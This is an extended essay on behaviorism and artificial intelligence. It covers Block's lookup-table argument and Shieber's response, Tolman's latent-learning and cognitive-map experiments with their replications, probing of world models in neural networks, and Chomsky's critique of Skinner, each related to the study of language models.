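Block considered these objections decisive against behaviorist accounts of belief, desire and pain, but not against a behaviorist account of intelligence. A person can pretend to be in pain, but it is hard to see how anything could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent. A behaviorist could therefore still define intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says. Block imagined a machine to refute that definition.

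Block imagines a machine that holds an hour-long typed conversation, as in Turing's test. Beforehand, a huge team of programmers lists everything the other person could type first and writes one sensible reply to each remark. They then do the same for everything the person could type next, and so on for the whole hour. During the conversation, the machine looks up what the person has typed so far and prints the stored reply. Its answers are always sensible, but Block judges it to have "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. He concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produced it. The argument rules out only some kinds of processing, so it doesn't require intelligent beings to think as humans do.

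The table would be enormous. Block starts from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words and supposes, arbitrarily by his own account, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. The programmers then need 10¹⁵ replies for the first question. Any of 10¹⁵ second questions can follow each of those replies, so the second question needs another 10³⁰. The total grows by a factor of 10¹⁵ with every question. It first exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, roughly 10⁸⁰, at the sixth question, which needs 10⁹⁰ replies. An hour's conversation of fifty questions and fifty replies needs 10⁷⁵⁰. Block's own figure, 10¹⁵⁰⁰, is larger because his machine stores whole conversations.

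The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, worked out how long such a machine could keep up a conversation. He assumes that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries only 5 bits of information, which makes about 16.7 bits a second. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible conversations, and the machine needs at least one bit of memory for each conversation. Shieber then gives it a memory the size of the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10⁻³⁵ meters across. That comes to roughly 2⁶¹⁰ bits, and 610 divided by 16.7 is about 37 seconds. Signals also have to cross the memory in time to produce an answer, which lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile and a trillion bits in each cubic centimeter would last less than six seconds.

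Block had expected this kind of objection, and replied that his machine only needs to be logically possible, because the behaviorist is defining a concept and a definition has to cover conceivable cases as well as real ones. For example, if someone defines a triangle as a shape with three equal sides, a single triangle with unequal sides refutes the definition, even if nobody can build it.

Both arguments succeed, but they address different claims. Block's machine is a counterexample to the claim that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly. Shieber's calculation supports treating sensible replies as evidence of intelligence, because a real machine that talks sensibly for an hour can't be relying on a complete table and must be producing its replies some other way. A researcher who reasons like this is drawing a conclusion about internal processing, an inference that the behaviorist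 definition was supposed to make unnecessary.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts that the table would be unintelligent. An automatic procedure could in principle convert an intelligent program into a table that gives the same answers, much as programmers convert slow code into fast code. He argues that anyone who credits the original program with mental states should credit the table with them too. But the table's intelligence may then depend on where it came from, which a conversation wouldn't reveal.

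A language model is far too small to contain Block's table. A trillion weights of 16 bits each come to about 2⁴⁴ bits, which by Shieber's arithmetic could hold a table for less than three seconds of conversation. But a published test of 1,000 questions needs a table of only 1,000 rows, and a model could easily have memorized that many answers. The physical argument is therefore a much better reason to trust open-ended questioning than to trust a high score on a fixed test.

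### "This model is overconfident"

Suppose a language model answers 100 questions, outputs a confidence of 90 percent for each answer, and gets 60 right. One researcher describes the model as overconfident. Another trains a probe on separate questions to estimate from the model's activations how likely an answer is to be correct. On the original 100 questions, the probe's estimates average 90 percent for the right answers and 15 percent for the wrong ones. The activations therefore contain information about which answers are wrong, even though the model's stated confidence was the same for every answer.

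Whether this counts against the first researcher depends on what the sentence meant.

| Position | What "overconfident" means | Relevant evidence | Can the probe overturn it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methodological behaviorism | Stated confidence exceeds accuracy | Answers and scores | No |
| Radical behaviorism | The same gap, which training history should explain | Effects of changing the training rewards | No, but it may help show how training produced the gap |
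| Logical behaviorism | The model tends to act surer than its accuracy warrants, including in situations nobody has tested | Any behavior, including bets | No, but it may suggest a behavioral test that could |
| Hypothetical construct | The model has an internal estimate of its accuracy, and the estimate is too high | Behavior, activations and interventions | Yes |

The logical behaviorist's claim could fail if the model's bets don match its stated confidence. Suppose a researcher offers the model a bet on each of its answers, which gains one point if the answer is right and loses four if it is wrong. At 90 percent confidence, accepting gains half a point on average (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4). At 15 percent, it loses 3.25 points. If the model says "90 percent" every time but declines the bet on most of the questions it got wrong, its stated confidence is too high but its betting is sensible. A logical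 behaviorist would then have to qualify the original sentence because of the bets, not because of the probe. An operationist would say that the percentages and the bets measure two different things, and that only the percentages show overconfidence.

Skinner would ask what the developers had rewarded. If human raters preferred answers that sounded certain, that could explain the 90 percent figures. The researcher could test this by training a copy of the model with rewards for accurate confidence.

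Watson, a methodological behaviorist, excluded mental states from psychology because only the person having them could observe them. Any researcher with access to a language model can record the same activations, so his main reason doesn't apply to these measurements, although his rule still forbids theories of internal processing.

The probe is evidence against only the claim that the model's internal estimate is too high, and it isn't enough to reject that claim without an intervention. If changing the activations along the probe's direction changed the model's bets, it would be more accurate to say that the model overstates its confidence than that it is overconfident.

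### Using behavioral tests without being a behaviorist

A researcher who gives the model only the 100 questions hasn't accepted any of these doctrines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes behaviorism as a doctrine from the much weaker demand for behavioral evidence, which almost every psychologist shares. The researcher may have no access to the model's weights, or may only want to know whether users should trust the model's stated confidence. She can still think that the model has an internal estimate of its accuracy, treat the 30-point gap as fallible evidence about that estimate, and revise her view in light of interventions on the activations. A methodological behaviorist would have excluded the estimate from study, Skinner would have said that it explained nothing, and Hempel would have said that claims about the estimate were really claims about the model's answers.

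## What did rats in mazes learn without reward, and do language models hold maps of their own?

Rats that explore a maze without food can learn a lot about it, but they show little of what they learned until food appears. Psychologists call this latent learning. Edward Tolman, a behaviorist unusually willing to attribute expectations to animals, proposed in 1948 that such rats build a "cognitive map" of the maze. Researchers have since looked for latent learning and maps in neural networks, where they can examine activations as well as behavior.

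### Food on the eleventh day

In 1929 Hugh Blodgett, a student of Tolman's at Berkeley, ran hungry rats through a maze once a day and counted an error whenever a rat entered a blind alley. One group found food at the end from the first day, and its errors fell steadily. Two other groups found food there only from the third day or the seventh. Until then, they ate in their home cages some time after each run, and their errors fell very little. Soon after they first found food in the maze, their errors dropped sharply.

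In 1930, Tolman and Charles Honzik ran rats for 17 days in a larger maze of 14 T-shaped units. Rats that never found food improved only slightly, while rats that always found it improved steadily. A third group found food only from day 11 onward. On day 12 their errors fell to about the level of the rats that had always found food, and they seem to have made slightly fewer errors than those rats in the last week, according to the caption in Macmillan's *Latent Learning*.

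A simple reinforcement theory has trouble explaining the timing of this result. The late-fed rats first found food at the end of their run on day 11, so it could not reduce their errors until day 12. By then they had had one rewarded run, the same number as the regularly fed rats had had before day 2. If only reward strengthens correct turns, the late-fed rats should have done as well on day 12 as the regularly fed rats did on day 2. Instead, they did about as well as rats that had had eleven rewarded runs. They must have learned something in the first ten days that their error counts did not show.

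Psychologists therefore distinguish learning, a change in what an animal knows or can do, from performance, which also depends on whether the animal has a reason to use what it learned. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) describes a related experiment in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they passed in a maze. When they later returned hungry or thirsty, they hurried to the right place. A low score can mean that the subject doesn't know the answer, or that nothing in the test gave it a reason to use what it knows.

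### What may have rewarded the unrewarded rats

Tolman and Honzik gave the control rats no food in the maze, but they took them out of it. *Tell me why*, an article on episodic memory, describes getting out as a small reward. Clark Hull, Tolman's rival, could use this to explain the sudden improvement. His later theory multiplied habit strength and drive by a third factor, incentive, which depends on the size of the reward. Suppose ten days of small rewards have given a rat a habit strength of 0.8, its drive is 0.5 and its incentive is only 0.1. Its tendency to take the correct turn is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.04. If food then raises the incentive to 1, the tendency jumps to 0.4, although the habit is no stronger.

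These numbers are invented, but they show that a reinforcement theory can produce the curve. The theory only works if learning is distinct from performance, since the habit was there before the rat acted on it. Researchers still dispute whether an animal can learn with no reinforcement at all, which is hard to test because every run has to end somehow.

*Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) summarizes an experiment by Karn and Munn. Some rats explored an empty maze and left it only when they reached the place where food would later be. Others explored for as long, but the experimenters lifted them out from arbitrary places. Once there was food, the rats that had left from its location learned fastest, as one would expect if leaving was a reward. But the rats lifted out from arbitrary places still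 learned faster than rats that had never explored. Leaving the maze can't have taught them a route to one particular place, so it probably explains only part of latent learning.

Menezes and colleagues also simulated the effect with a successor representation. This is a table that records, for each place and each possible move, how often the animal can expect to visit every other place afterwards, with later visits counting for less. Suppose a right turn leads through a corridor to the goal, while a left turn leads into a blind alley and the rat has to come back. If each further step multiplies a visit's weight by 0.9, the goal gets a weight of 0.9 after a right turn (two steps) and 0.9³ = 0.729 after a left turn (four steps). The program values a turn by multiplying these weights by the reward at each place. While the goal is empty, both turns are worth 0 and the simulated rat has no reason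 to prefer one. When the goal is worth 5, the right turn is worth 4.5 and the left turn about 3.6.

Finding food once therefore changes the value of every turn, without the animal having to relearn the maze. In Menezes and colleagues' simulation, agents that had first explored a version of Tolman's maze for 50 unrewarded trials reached the food faster than agents that hadn't. Like Karn and Munn's rats, agents also did best when their exploration had ended at the future goal, but this may be partly because the program replayed their time there to imitate confinement in the goal box. The table isn't much of a map, because it records only what has tended to follow what, given how the animal moved, and contains no distances or directions. Latent learning is therefore evidence that rats store something about a maze, but it leaves open whether what they store has the form of a map.

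The experiments gave mixed results. Philip Jensen ran three studies for his thesis, *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning*. One result was hard to explain by reinforcement and another by Tolman's theory, so he favored a third account. Students seldom hear about these mixed results. Robert Jensen reviewed 48 introductory textbooks in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* (2006) and found several persistent errors. Textbooks claimed that the experiments had proved reinforcement unnecessary, that behavioral theories could not explain them, and that the cognitive map was the only explanation. They also described B. F. Skinner as a stimulus-response theorist who thought learning required reinforcement. Macmillan's caption repeats a small version of the first error in describing the late-fed rats as improving on day 12 "even though they had never received reinforcements",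 when they had found food the day before.

### A shortcut that few other rats have taken

A map should let its user work out a new route. Tolman, Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish tested this in 1946. They trained 56 rats to cross a round table and follow one long, winding path to food. After five full runs, they blocked that path and added 18 new ones radiating from the table. Path 6 led almost straight to where the food had been. Of the 53 rats that chose a path, 19 (36 percent) chose path 6. The researchers left the six leftmost paths out of the scoring. If the rats had spread evenly over the other twelve, each path would have had between four and five rats.

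Other laboratories have mostly failed to replicate this famous result. Kim (2022), in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, gives the percentages for several attempts. George Gentry and colleagues repeated the experiment with rats in 1947, then tried it again with nine extra training runs in case the rats had not learned enough. Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, built a virtual copy of the maze for people.

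| Experiment | Took the shortcut (path 6) | Took a path beside the blocked one (9 or 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish, rats | 36% | 9.5% |
| Gentry, rats | 0% | 37.5% |
| Gentry, rats with extra training | 0% | 30% |
| Wilson and Wilson, people, no lamp near the goal | 5% | 35% |

Tolman's maze had a lamp near the food, the only light in the room, and it stayed on during the test. The rats may have just walked toward it. When Wilson and Wilson put a light in the same place, 20 percent of their participants took path 6, more than took any other path. But the lamp doesn't explain why none of Gentry's rats took the shortcut, since they had the lamp too, and he even tried a brighter bulb.

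Tolman had considered the lamp himself. The new paths were only 10 degrees apart, so he argued that rats heading for a light should also have chosen paths 5 and 7, on either side of the shortcut, path 6. Only 4 and 6 percent did. Gentry pointed out that the same reasoning counts against a map, because rats following one should also have spread their choices over neighboring paths unless the map was remarkably exact.

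*Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) collects 47 experiments from 13 studies, including the original. Subjects chose the shortcut more often than chance in 17 percent of the experiments. In 32 percent they favored a path next to the blocked one, and in 26 percent they had no clear preference. Differences in the rats' breeding, sex or amount of training don't explain the original result, but an unreported cue may. Ritchie found a year later that rats in another of Tolman's mazes had been orienting toward their home cages, which stood in the same room. Duvelle and Grieves conclude that the experiment is poor evidence of a map on its own, and that seems right.

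Better evidence comes from Xu, Girardi-Schappo and colleagues (2024), who in *Shortcutting from self-motion signals reveals a cognitive map in mice* trained mice to find food at one site and then at another, without landmarks. In one recorded test with no food at either site, a mouse went to the newer site, then headed across the arena toward the older one, checking holes on the way. Krishnan and Cowan (2024), in *Building a cognitive map through self-motion*, explain that mice can build a cognitive map from their own movements if their starting point has a fixed relation to the goal.

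Rats can also learn either a place, as Tolman held, or a turn, as Hull held, depending on the conditions. Goodman (2021), in *Place vs. Response Learning*, describes a cross-shaped maze in which a rat always starts from the north arm and finds food in the west arm. The rat could learn to go to the west arm or to turn right, and its behavior during training would be the same. When the experimenter then starts it from the south arm, a rat that learned the place turns left, while one that learned the turn goes right. Tolman's group thought place learning was more natural, but other laboratories found that the amount of training, the visible surroundings and the rat's emotional state could each affect which kind of learning prevailed. Later work linked place learning mainly to the hippocampus and turn learning to part of the striatum, another brain region.

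### What Tolman meant by a map

Delmore (2024), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that Tolman's 1948 article was part of a quarrel among behaviorists, not the break with behaviorism that many textbooks describe. Tolman objected to colleagues such as Hull who treated the brain as a telephone switchboard that connected incoming signals to outgoing ones. He preferred to compare it to a map control room, where the animal selects and arranges what comes in. Delmore reads the map as a metaphor for variables that psychologists needed and physiologists would overlook.

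Tolman's later record supports Delmore. Tolman hardly mentioned the maps for the rest of his career, and in 1959 he wrote that his talk of beliefs, expectancies and representations was "merely an aid to thinking" and that he was setting up a logic for predicting behavior. But Delmore has difficulty explaining Tolman's statement in the 1948 article that "something like a field map of the environment gets established in the rat's brain". Delmore replies that a "field map" was a kind of diagram Tolman had long used to represent the forces acting on an animal. That may be right, but it is odd to say that a diagram gets established in a brain, so Tolman may not have had a settled view.

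As with Hull's "drive", looking inside an animal can confirm or refute the claim that it has a map only if "map" names a hypothetical construct and not an intervening variable. Researchers who look for maps in neural networks treat the map as a hypothetical construct.

### When does a network have a world model?

Machine-learning researchers usually speak of a "world model" and often disagree about what they mean. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "World Model"?, propose a definition that experimenters can test. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room, the network's input is the picture from the robot's camera, and the model is the robot's position on a simplified floor plan. The network contains this model if a simple function can read the position off its activations. In symbols,

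g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

Here w is the state of the room, α turns it into a camera picture, f₁ turns the picture into activations, and g reads a position from the activations. On the other side, φ maps the state of the room directly to the position on the plan. Both g and φ have to be simple, as a probe does, or almost any network would pass.

Li and colleagues count an internal model as learned only if no equally simple function could get the same information from the input. In tic-tac-toe, for example, a simple probe could determine what is in the center square from the list of moves alone, by checking whether X or O ever moved there. Finding that information in a network's activations would therefore show only that the network had preserved it. Ordinary text raises the same problem. Statistics about which words occur together already contain rough information about geography, so a probe that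 locates cities from a model's activations may succeed partly because of those statistics.

Accurate behavior is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet the definition. A program could track tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up each sequence of moves in a table, much like Block's conversation machine, but Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. Their definition also doesn't require any ability to predict the results of actions, so a network can meet it by representing where things are now. Tolman required more of a map, because the rat had to know where an untried path would lead.

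### Reading a board from a list of moves

The best-known search for a world model used the board game Othello. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next move in some 20 million randomly generated games, written as lists of squares such as "D3, C5". The network was never shown a board or the rules, yet the moves it chose were almost always legal. When the researchers removed all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, about a quarter of all possible games, from the training set, the network still chose legal moves in those games, which it could not have memorized.

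Othello is a better test than tic-tac-toe because a player captures discs by turning them over, and a disc can change color many times. The list of moves shows which squares are occupied, but working out the colors requires following every capture. The researchers trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. A small nonlinear probe was wrong about 1.7 percent of the time, while a linear one was wrong about a fifth of the time. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes work very well when trained to tell whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, so labeling discs "mine" and "yours" is more useful for prediction than labeling them black and white.

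Li's group then altered the activations until the probe read one disc as having the other color, let the network continue, and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average difference from about 2.7 moves to about 0.1. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network wasn't just recalling a similar game.

Tolman had to infer what was inside his rats from what they did, and a lamp, a habit or a row of cages might have produced the same choices. A probe can show that information is present inside a network, but the researcher still has to infer that the network uses it. In the Othello study, for example, a probe could read about three quarters of the squares correctly from a network with random weights. That untrained network could not play, but enough of the move list passed through it for the probe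 to recover much of the board. The intervention rules out the possibility that the trained network also carries the information without using it, at least for the task of choosing legal moves.

### Good directions from a bad map

A network can also predict well without a coherent overall picture of the world. Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed this in 2024 with networks trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in Manhattan. Nearly every turn the networks proposed was possible. But a network with a consistent map should also allow the same continuations after any two routes that end at the same intersection, and be able to distinguish routes that end at different ones. The networks often failed these checks. When Vafa's team reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' answers, it contained streets that don't exist and some that could only have been flyovers crossing other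 streets.

The fault became clear when the networks had to handle detours. When the researchers closed just 1 percent of the streets, one network's success rate fell from nearly 100 to 67 percent. Networks trained on random wandering handled detours better than networks trained on efficient routes, whose training data had few examples of a driver recovering from a wrong turn. The same checks gave mixed results for Othello. The network trained on random games did well on them, but one trained on championship games did not, although it also chose mostly legal moves.

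This experiment is closer to Tolman's than the Othello probes are. Vafa's team blocked familiar routes thousands of times and observed how the networks responded, with no cue like the lamp that may have guided Tolman's rats. The failures are good evidence that these networks had no consistent map of the whole city. The networks may still have had useful knowledge of it, since a driver can know many neighborhoods well and be wrong about how they connect.

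In a 2025 follow-up, Vafa and another group of colleagues trained a network that accurately predicted the orbits of planets. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets. If the network had learned Newton's law of gravity to predict orbits, this should have been easy. But the forces it predicted followed nonsensical laws, which differed depending on the sample of data. The networks in all these studies were each trained for a single narrow task, so the results may not apply to large language models.

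### Latent learning in language models

Pretraining gives a language model no rewards, but it corrects the model at every word, whereas Blodgett's rats got no such correction at each turn. Learning without rewards in pretraining is therefore not enough to show latent learning in Tolman's sense. To test for that, researchers have to show that a model learned something its training task didn't require and could use it later.

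In *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) imitated the schedule of the maze experiments. They had six small models answer mathematics problems without checking the answers, then introduced rewards for correct ones. Models trained in these two stages had final average scores 0.4 to 3.1 points higher than models rewarded throughout.

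The first stage was not much like a maze without food, because the program treated every answer as equally good and trained the model to make its own answers more likely. In Hull's terms, it reinforced all of them. The scores also rose straight away, whereas Blodgett's rats improved little until they were given food. Llama-3.1-8B's average rose from 9.4 to 22.3 before it received any reward for correct answers. The model may already have been able to solve many of the problems and become more consistent in how it answered. If so, its performance changed while it learned little mathematics, which is the opposite of latent learning.

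The final advantage is also small. Two of the six tests have only 30 and 40 questions, so a few answers can move the average. The largest gain is 3.1 points, and five extra correct answers on those two tests account for 2.5 of them. Xiong and colleagues also offer a proof that unrewarded training should help, but the proof assumes that the answers the training favors tend to be better. Their method may be useful, but they use Tolman's term without testing his claim.

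Lampinen and colleagues use the term more carefully. They ask whether a model that learns something for one task can use it for a sufficiently different one, and conclude that models mostly can't if the information is stored only in their weights. A model that has learned from training that Plato taught Aristotle may answer "Who did Plato teach?" but fail on "Who taught Aristotle?" Researchers call this the reversal curse. If the sentence is in the prompt, the same model can answer both questions. Lampinen and colleagues see the same kind of failure in the reversal curse and in an agent that has learned to reach one object in a maze but can't navigate to another it passed on the way.

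That does test Tolman's claim about latent learning, and the models do worse than the rats. Other studies have found models combining facts from separate training documents, though usually with low success. Lampinen and colleagues could often fix the failure by retrieving the original training example and putting it in the model's context. But they chose the relevant example themselves, so the result shows that a good memory would help, but not that the model could search one well.

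### A family tree in the prompt

Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, gave 11 open models short statements such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol" and asked about a relationship that the text implied but didn't state, such as whether Alice is Carol's grandmother. Models with more than about ten billion weights reliably answered correctly on most of the 14 kinds of problem, including who is older than whom. They still succeeded when random three-letter strings replaced the names, so they weren't relying on prior knowledge of the names.

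The researchers then tested how a model stores the relationships. It might attach a label to each person, so that its activations at "Beth" include "has mother Alice". Or it might store a nameless structure, in which one person has a daughter who has a daughter, and attach names to the positions. To find out which, they ran the model on a second family, Daisy, Eve and Fiona, and replaced its activations at "Beth" with those for Eve. If Eve's activations had included the label "has mother Daisy", the model should have given Daisy as her mother. Instead it gave Alice as her mother and Carol as her daughter, so Eve had taken Beth's position in the first family.

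They also made the model answer as if two people in the family had swapped roles. They first subtracted the activations for a name in one position from the activations for the same name in another, which left a pattern for the change of position alone. They then added that pattern to the activations for one person and subtracted it from those for the other.

These experiments test Tolman's claim about maps, in the stronger sense that he later disowned, but not latent learning, because the model reads the relationships immediately before the question. The models drew conclusions that nobody had stated, and the interventions showed that they used the stored structure to do so. But Qin and colleagues found that this structure was not quite a map. The models mostly stored separate links between pairs and combined them when a question required it, without first placing everyone in a single layout.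 A rat could find a shortcut in the same way if it remembered the length and direction of each stretch of path and added them up when it found its way blocked. Tolman could not have distinguished it from a rat with a complete map, because both would behave the same way at the choice point.

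## What did Chomsky's review of Skinner argue, and does it hold up?

Noam Chomsky, a linguist at MIT, argued in 1959 that Skinner's account of language only looked scientific. Skinner explained speech with words such as "stimulus" and "reinforcement", which have clear meanings in experiments on rats and pigeons. Chomsky thought that when applied to speech, these words either described almost nothing or meant no more than "refer" and "want". That argument mostly holds up, although some of his others don't. It is also a useful test of any psychological term applied to a language model.

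### What Skinner was trying to do

The B. F. Skinner Foundation traces *Verbal Behavior* (1957) to a dinner in 1934, when Skinner explained behaviorism to the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead. Whitehead granted that science might account for most human behavior but made an exception for speech. He challenged Skinner to explain why he, Whitehead, was sitting there saying "No black scorpion is falling upon this table." Skinner began writing the book the next morning.

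Skinner wanted to use people's surroundings and history of reinforcement to predict and influence what they say. He therefore classified speech by what controls it and paid little attention to grammatical form. A thirsty man produces a mand (as in "demand") when he says "water" because he needs it and because listeners have usually responded by bringing some. A child who says the same word at the sight of a puddle produces a tact (as in "contact"), which is a response to a particular object or event. An intraverbal is a response to other words, such as "Paris" in reply to "capital of France".

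A commentary by the B. F. Skinner Foundation (2014) notes that the book introduced names for these classes but almost no new principles of behavior. Skinner took his principles from earlier laboratory work and applied them to hundreds of examples. His account therefore depended on whether the principles still meant the same thing outside the laboratory.

### The painting on the wall

*A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (Chomsky, 1959) questioned whether "stimulus" and "response" keep their laboratory meaning when the subject is a person talking. In Skinner's box, the experimenter knows whether the light is on before the rat moves, and a machine records each press of the bar. Under Skinner's strict definition, something counts as a stimulus only if a reproducible law connects it to a response, and nobody had found such laws for more than a tiny part of ordinary speech. If Skinner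 relaxed the definition to cover everything people say, his terms might be "mere homonyms" of the laboratory ones, with little of their meaning. Chomsky accused him of using the strict sense to show that his system was scientific and the loose sense to show that it covered language.

Skinner held that when a person looks at a painting and says "Dutch", subtle properties of the painting control the response. Chomsky asked what Skinner would have said if the viewer had instead remarked "Clashes with the wallpaper", "Tilted", or "Remember our camping trip last summer?" Skinner could only have replied that a different property was in control each time. A painting has as many properties as there are ways to describe it, so he could always find one that fitted, but only after the viewer had spoken. His theory could therefore accommodate any remark without predicting it. The remark depends on which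 property the viewer happened to notice, and that is a fact about the viewer's mind.

Skinner's answer to Whitehead shows the problem. At the end of *Verbal Behavior*, he suggested that the black scorpion stood for behaviorism, which they had been discussing at dinner. The guess is clever, but he could not have made it before Whitehead spoke.

Chomsky made a parallel argument about reinforcement. Skinner defined a reinforcing stimulus by its power to strengthen behavior. Chomsky thought this definition adequate for comparing schedules of food pellets, but it makes "reinforcement strengthens behavior" true by definition. To claim that people learn language through reinforcement, Skinner needed a way to identify a reinforcer without first observing that learning had occurred. His examples show that he was far from having one. He wrote that a child is reinforced automatically by making a noise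 like an airplane, and a writer by the thought of readers centuries later. A pellet strengthens a rat's behavior by arriving, but those readers do not exist yet. Chomsky concluded that "X is reinforced by Y" had become a way of saying that X wants Y, likes it, or hopes for it, and that it blurred the differences between these.

He found the same fault in Skinner's account of requests. It may make sense to say that someone who asks for salt has gone without salt. But someone who says "Take me for a ride" would have to be suffering from a lack of rides, and the only evidence of that is the request.

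### What Chomsky did not object to

Chomsky wrote that anyone looking for the causes of behavior has to work from the record of inputs and outputs, and that this merely defines the problem. People sometimes remember his review as an attack on studying only inputs and outputs, but he objected to Skinner's assumption that a simple function connects the two and that the speaker contributes almost nothing to it. To predict the behavior of a complex organism "(or machine)", he wrote, one would expect to need its internal structure and its ways of processing information as well as the stimuli. Psychologists without independent physiological evidence would have to infer that structure from behavior. Researchers who can read a language model's activations have independent evidence, so they can check such inferences in a way that he could not.

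He was also noncommittal about how children learn to talk. He wrote that their abilities might be largely innate or might develop through learning or maturation of the nervous system, and he saw no evidence for any specific claim about how much feedback contributes. His argument against Skinner's vocabulary doesn't depend on his better-known theory of innate grammar.

In a preface to a 1967 reprint, Chomsky said he had meant the review as a critique of behaviorist speculation in general, which he now preferred to call "empiricist", and that he saw no way to improve Skinner's proposals substantially within that framework. This broader claim is much riskier than his criticism of Skinner, because someone could explain language learning as the product of experience without using any of Skinner's terms.

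### The replies

Skinner did not answer the review. In a lecture that appears in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's edition of *Verbal Behavior*, he recalled reading half a dozen pages, deciding that Chomsky had missed the point, and stopping there. He admitted that he had probably shirked a responsibility, and was glad that Kenneth MacCorquodale had answered Chomsky. MacCorquodale had earlier worked with Paul Meehl to distinguish intervening variables from hypothetical constructs.

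In a 1970 reply, MacCorquodale grouped Chomsky's objections into three claims: *Verbal Behavior* was an untested hypothesis, its technical terms merely paraphrased traditional ones, and speech is too complex to explain without a theory of neurological and genetic processes.

He accepted that the book was a hypothesis but didn't consider that a fault. He argued that Skinner had taken principles with good experimental support and proposed that they also govern speech, and that Chomsky had produced no data to the contrary. David Palmer, a behavior analyst, made the same defense in 2006, arguing correctly that scientists routinely use laboratory principles to interpret events they can't experiment on. Physicists, for example, explain the tides by gravity although nobody can remove the moon to test the explanation. But they can measure the moon's mass and distance without looking at the sea, and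 their tide predictions could turn out wrong. Skinner's account of the painting included no independent measurements of this kind and no predictions that could fail.

The hypothesis has now been tested to some extent. *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) cites a count of 369 empirical studies of Skinner's verbal operants between 2004 and 2016. *A Modern Collaborative Behavior Analytic Approach to Incidental Naming* acknowledges that the book inspired far less basic research than Skinner's animal work, but says it has played a fundamental part in treatments for young children with language deficits. For example, a therapist can put juice where a child can see it and hand it over only when the child asks. Here "stimulus" and "reinforcement" keep their laboratory meanings, because the therapist controls both. Success with this method is good evidence that reinforcement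 can teach children to use words, but not that most children learn to talk that way.

MacCorquodale replied to the paraphrase objection that saying a stimulus controls a remark makes a claim about what caused the remark, while saying the remark refers to something does not. An experimenter could test such a claim by straightening the frame and seeing whether viewers stop saying "Tilted". This answers part of Chomsky's objection, because experimenters can then identify some stimuli without relying on the remark alone. The test works less well for the remark about the camping trip, where the experimenter would hardly know what to change, and it still doesn't predict which remark a viewer will make.

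In the early 1970s Chomsky responded that MacCorquodale had misunderstood him. He said he had argued that Skinner's claims were plainly false if taken literally and empty otherwise, so he had not tried to disprove them with data. In an interview published in 2006 he stood by the review.

MacCorquodale replied to Chomsky's point about complexity by arguing that simple processes can combine to produce complicated behavior. Language models support his argument, because a short rule for adjusting their weights leads to complex output. But the resulting weights are complicated too, and a researcher who knows only the rule can't explain a particular answer. MacCorquodale was right that complex speech doesn't require a complex learning process, and Chomsky was right that the speaker's internal structure still matters.

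Some of Chomsky's criticisms were unfair. He spent much of one section on evidence, including Blodgett's experiments with rats, against the theory that learning requires the reduction of a drive such as hunger. Skinner rejected this theory too, which Chomsky mentioned only in passing. Chomsky also joked that nobody could respond properly to "Your money or your life" without having been killed before, but a person can learn about threats from milder ones.

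Chomsky's criticism of "response strength", the basic quantity in Skinner's system, holds up better. Skinner defined it as the probability of a response, but also judged it by speed, loudness and repetition. Chomsky pointed out that murmuring "Beautiful" after a long silence may impress a painting's owner as much as shrieking it at once. Behavior analysts still disagree about the term. *On the “Strength” of Behavior* lists many who have criticized it, largely for failing to predict or explain behavior, and names Palmer among those who find it useful.

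*How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?* says that Skinner overstated his case, but that textbooks often present the debate as though Chomsky simply won. Chomsky did win the argument about Skinner's terminology, but he didn't show that reinforcement plays no part in learning to speak, and he himself wrote that it was an important factor.

### Do the terms keep their meaning in a language model?

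Skinner's vocabulary sometimes fits language models better than it fits people. The "probability of a response" was unclear when he applied it to human speakers, but a language model computes a probability for every possible next word. Suppose a researcher gives a model a written description of a painting, and it assigns a probability of 0.30 to "Dutch". When she deletes the sentence about a windmill, the probability drops to 0.05. When she restores that sentence and deletes the one about the frame, the probability returns to 0.30. She has measured stimulus control in nearly the strict sense, because she chose the stimulus in advance and held everything else fixed. To find out how the windmill sentence affected the answer, she would still have to look inside the model.

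The meaning of "reinforcement" changed more when machine learning adopted the term. In ordinary reinforcement learning, researchers know an answer's score before they check whether the answer has become more likely, so Chomsky's charge of circularity doesn't apply. But the concept is no longer quite Skinner's. He defined a reinforcer by its effect, while machine-learning researchers define a reward by the number they assign. Many training programs compare each score with the average for several answers to the same question. If two answers score 1 and 0.2, the average is 0.6, and the program makes the second answer less likely even though its reward was positive. By Skinner's definition, the 0.2 did not reinforce anything. Anyone can check whether a particular reward is a reinforcer in his sense.

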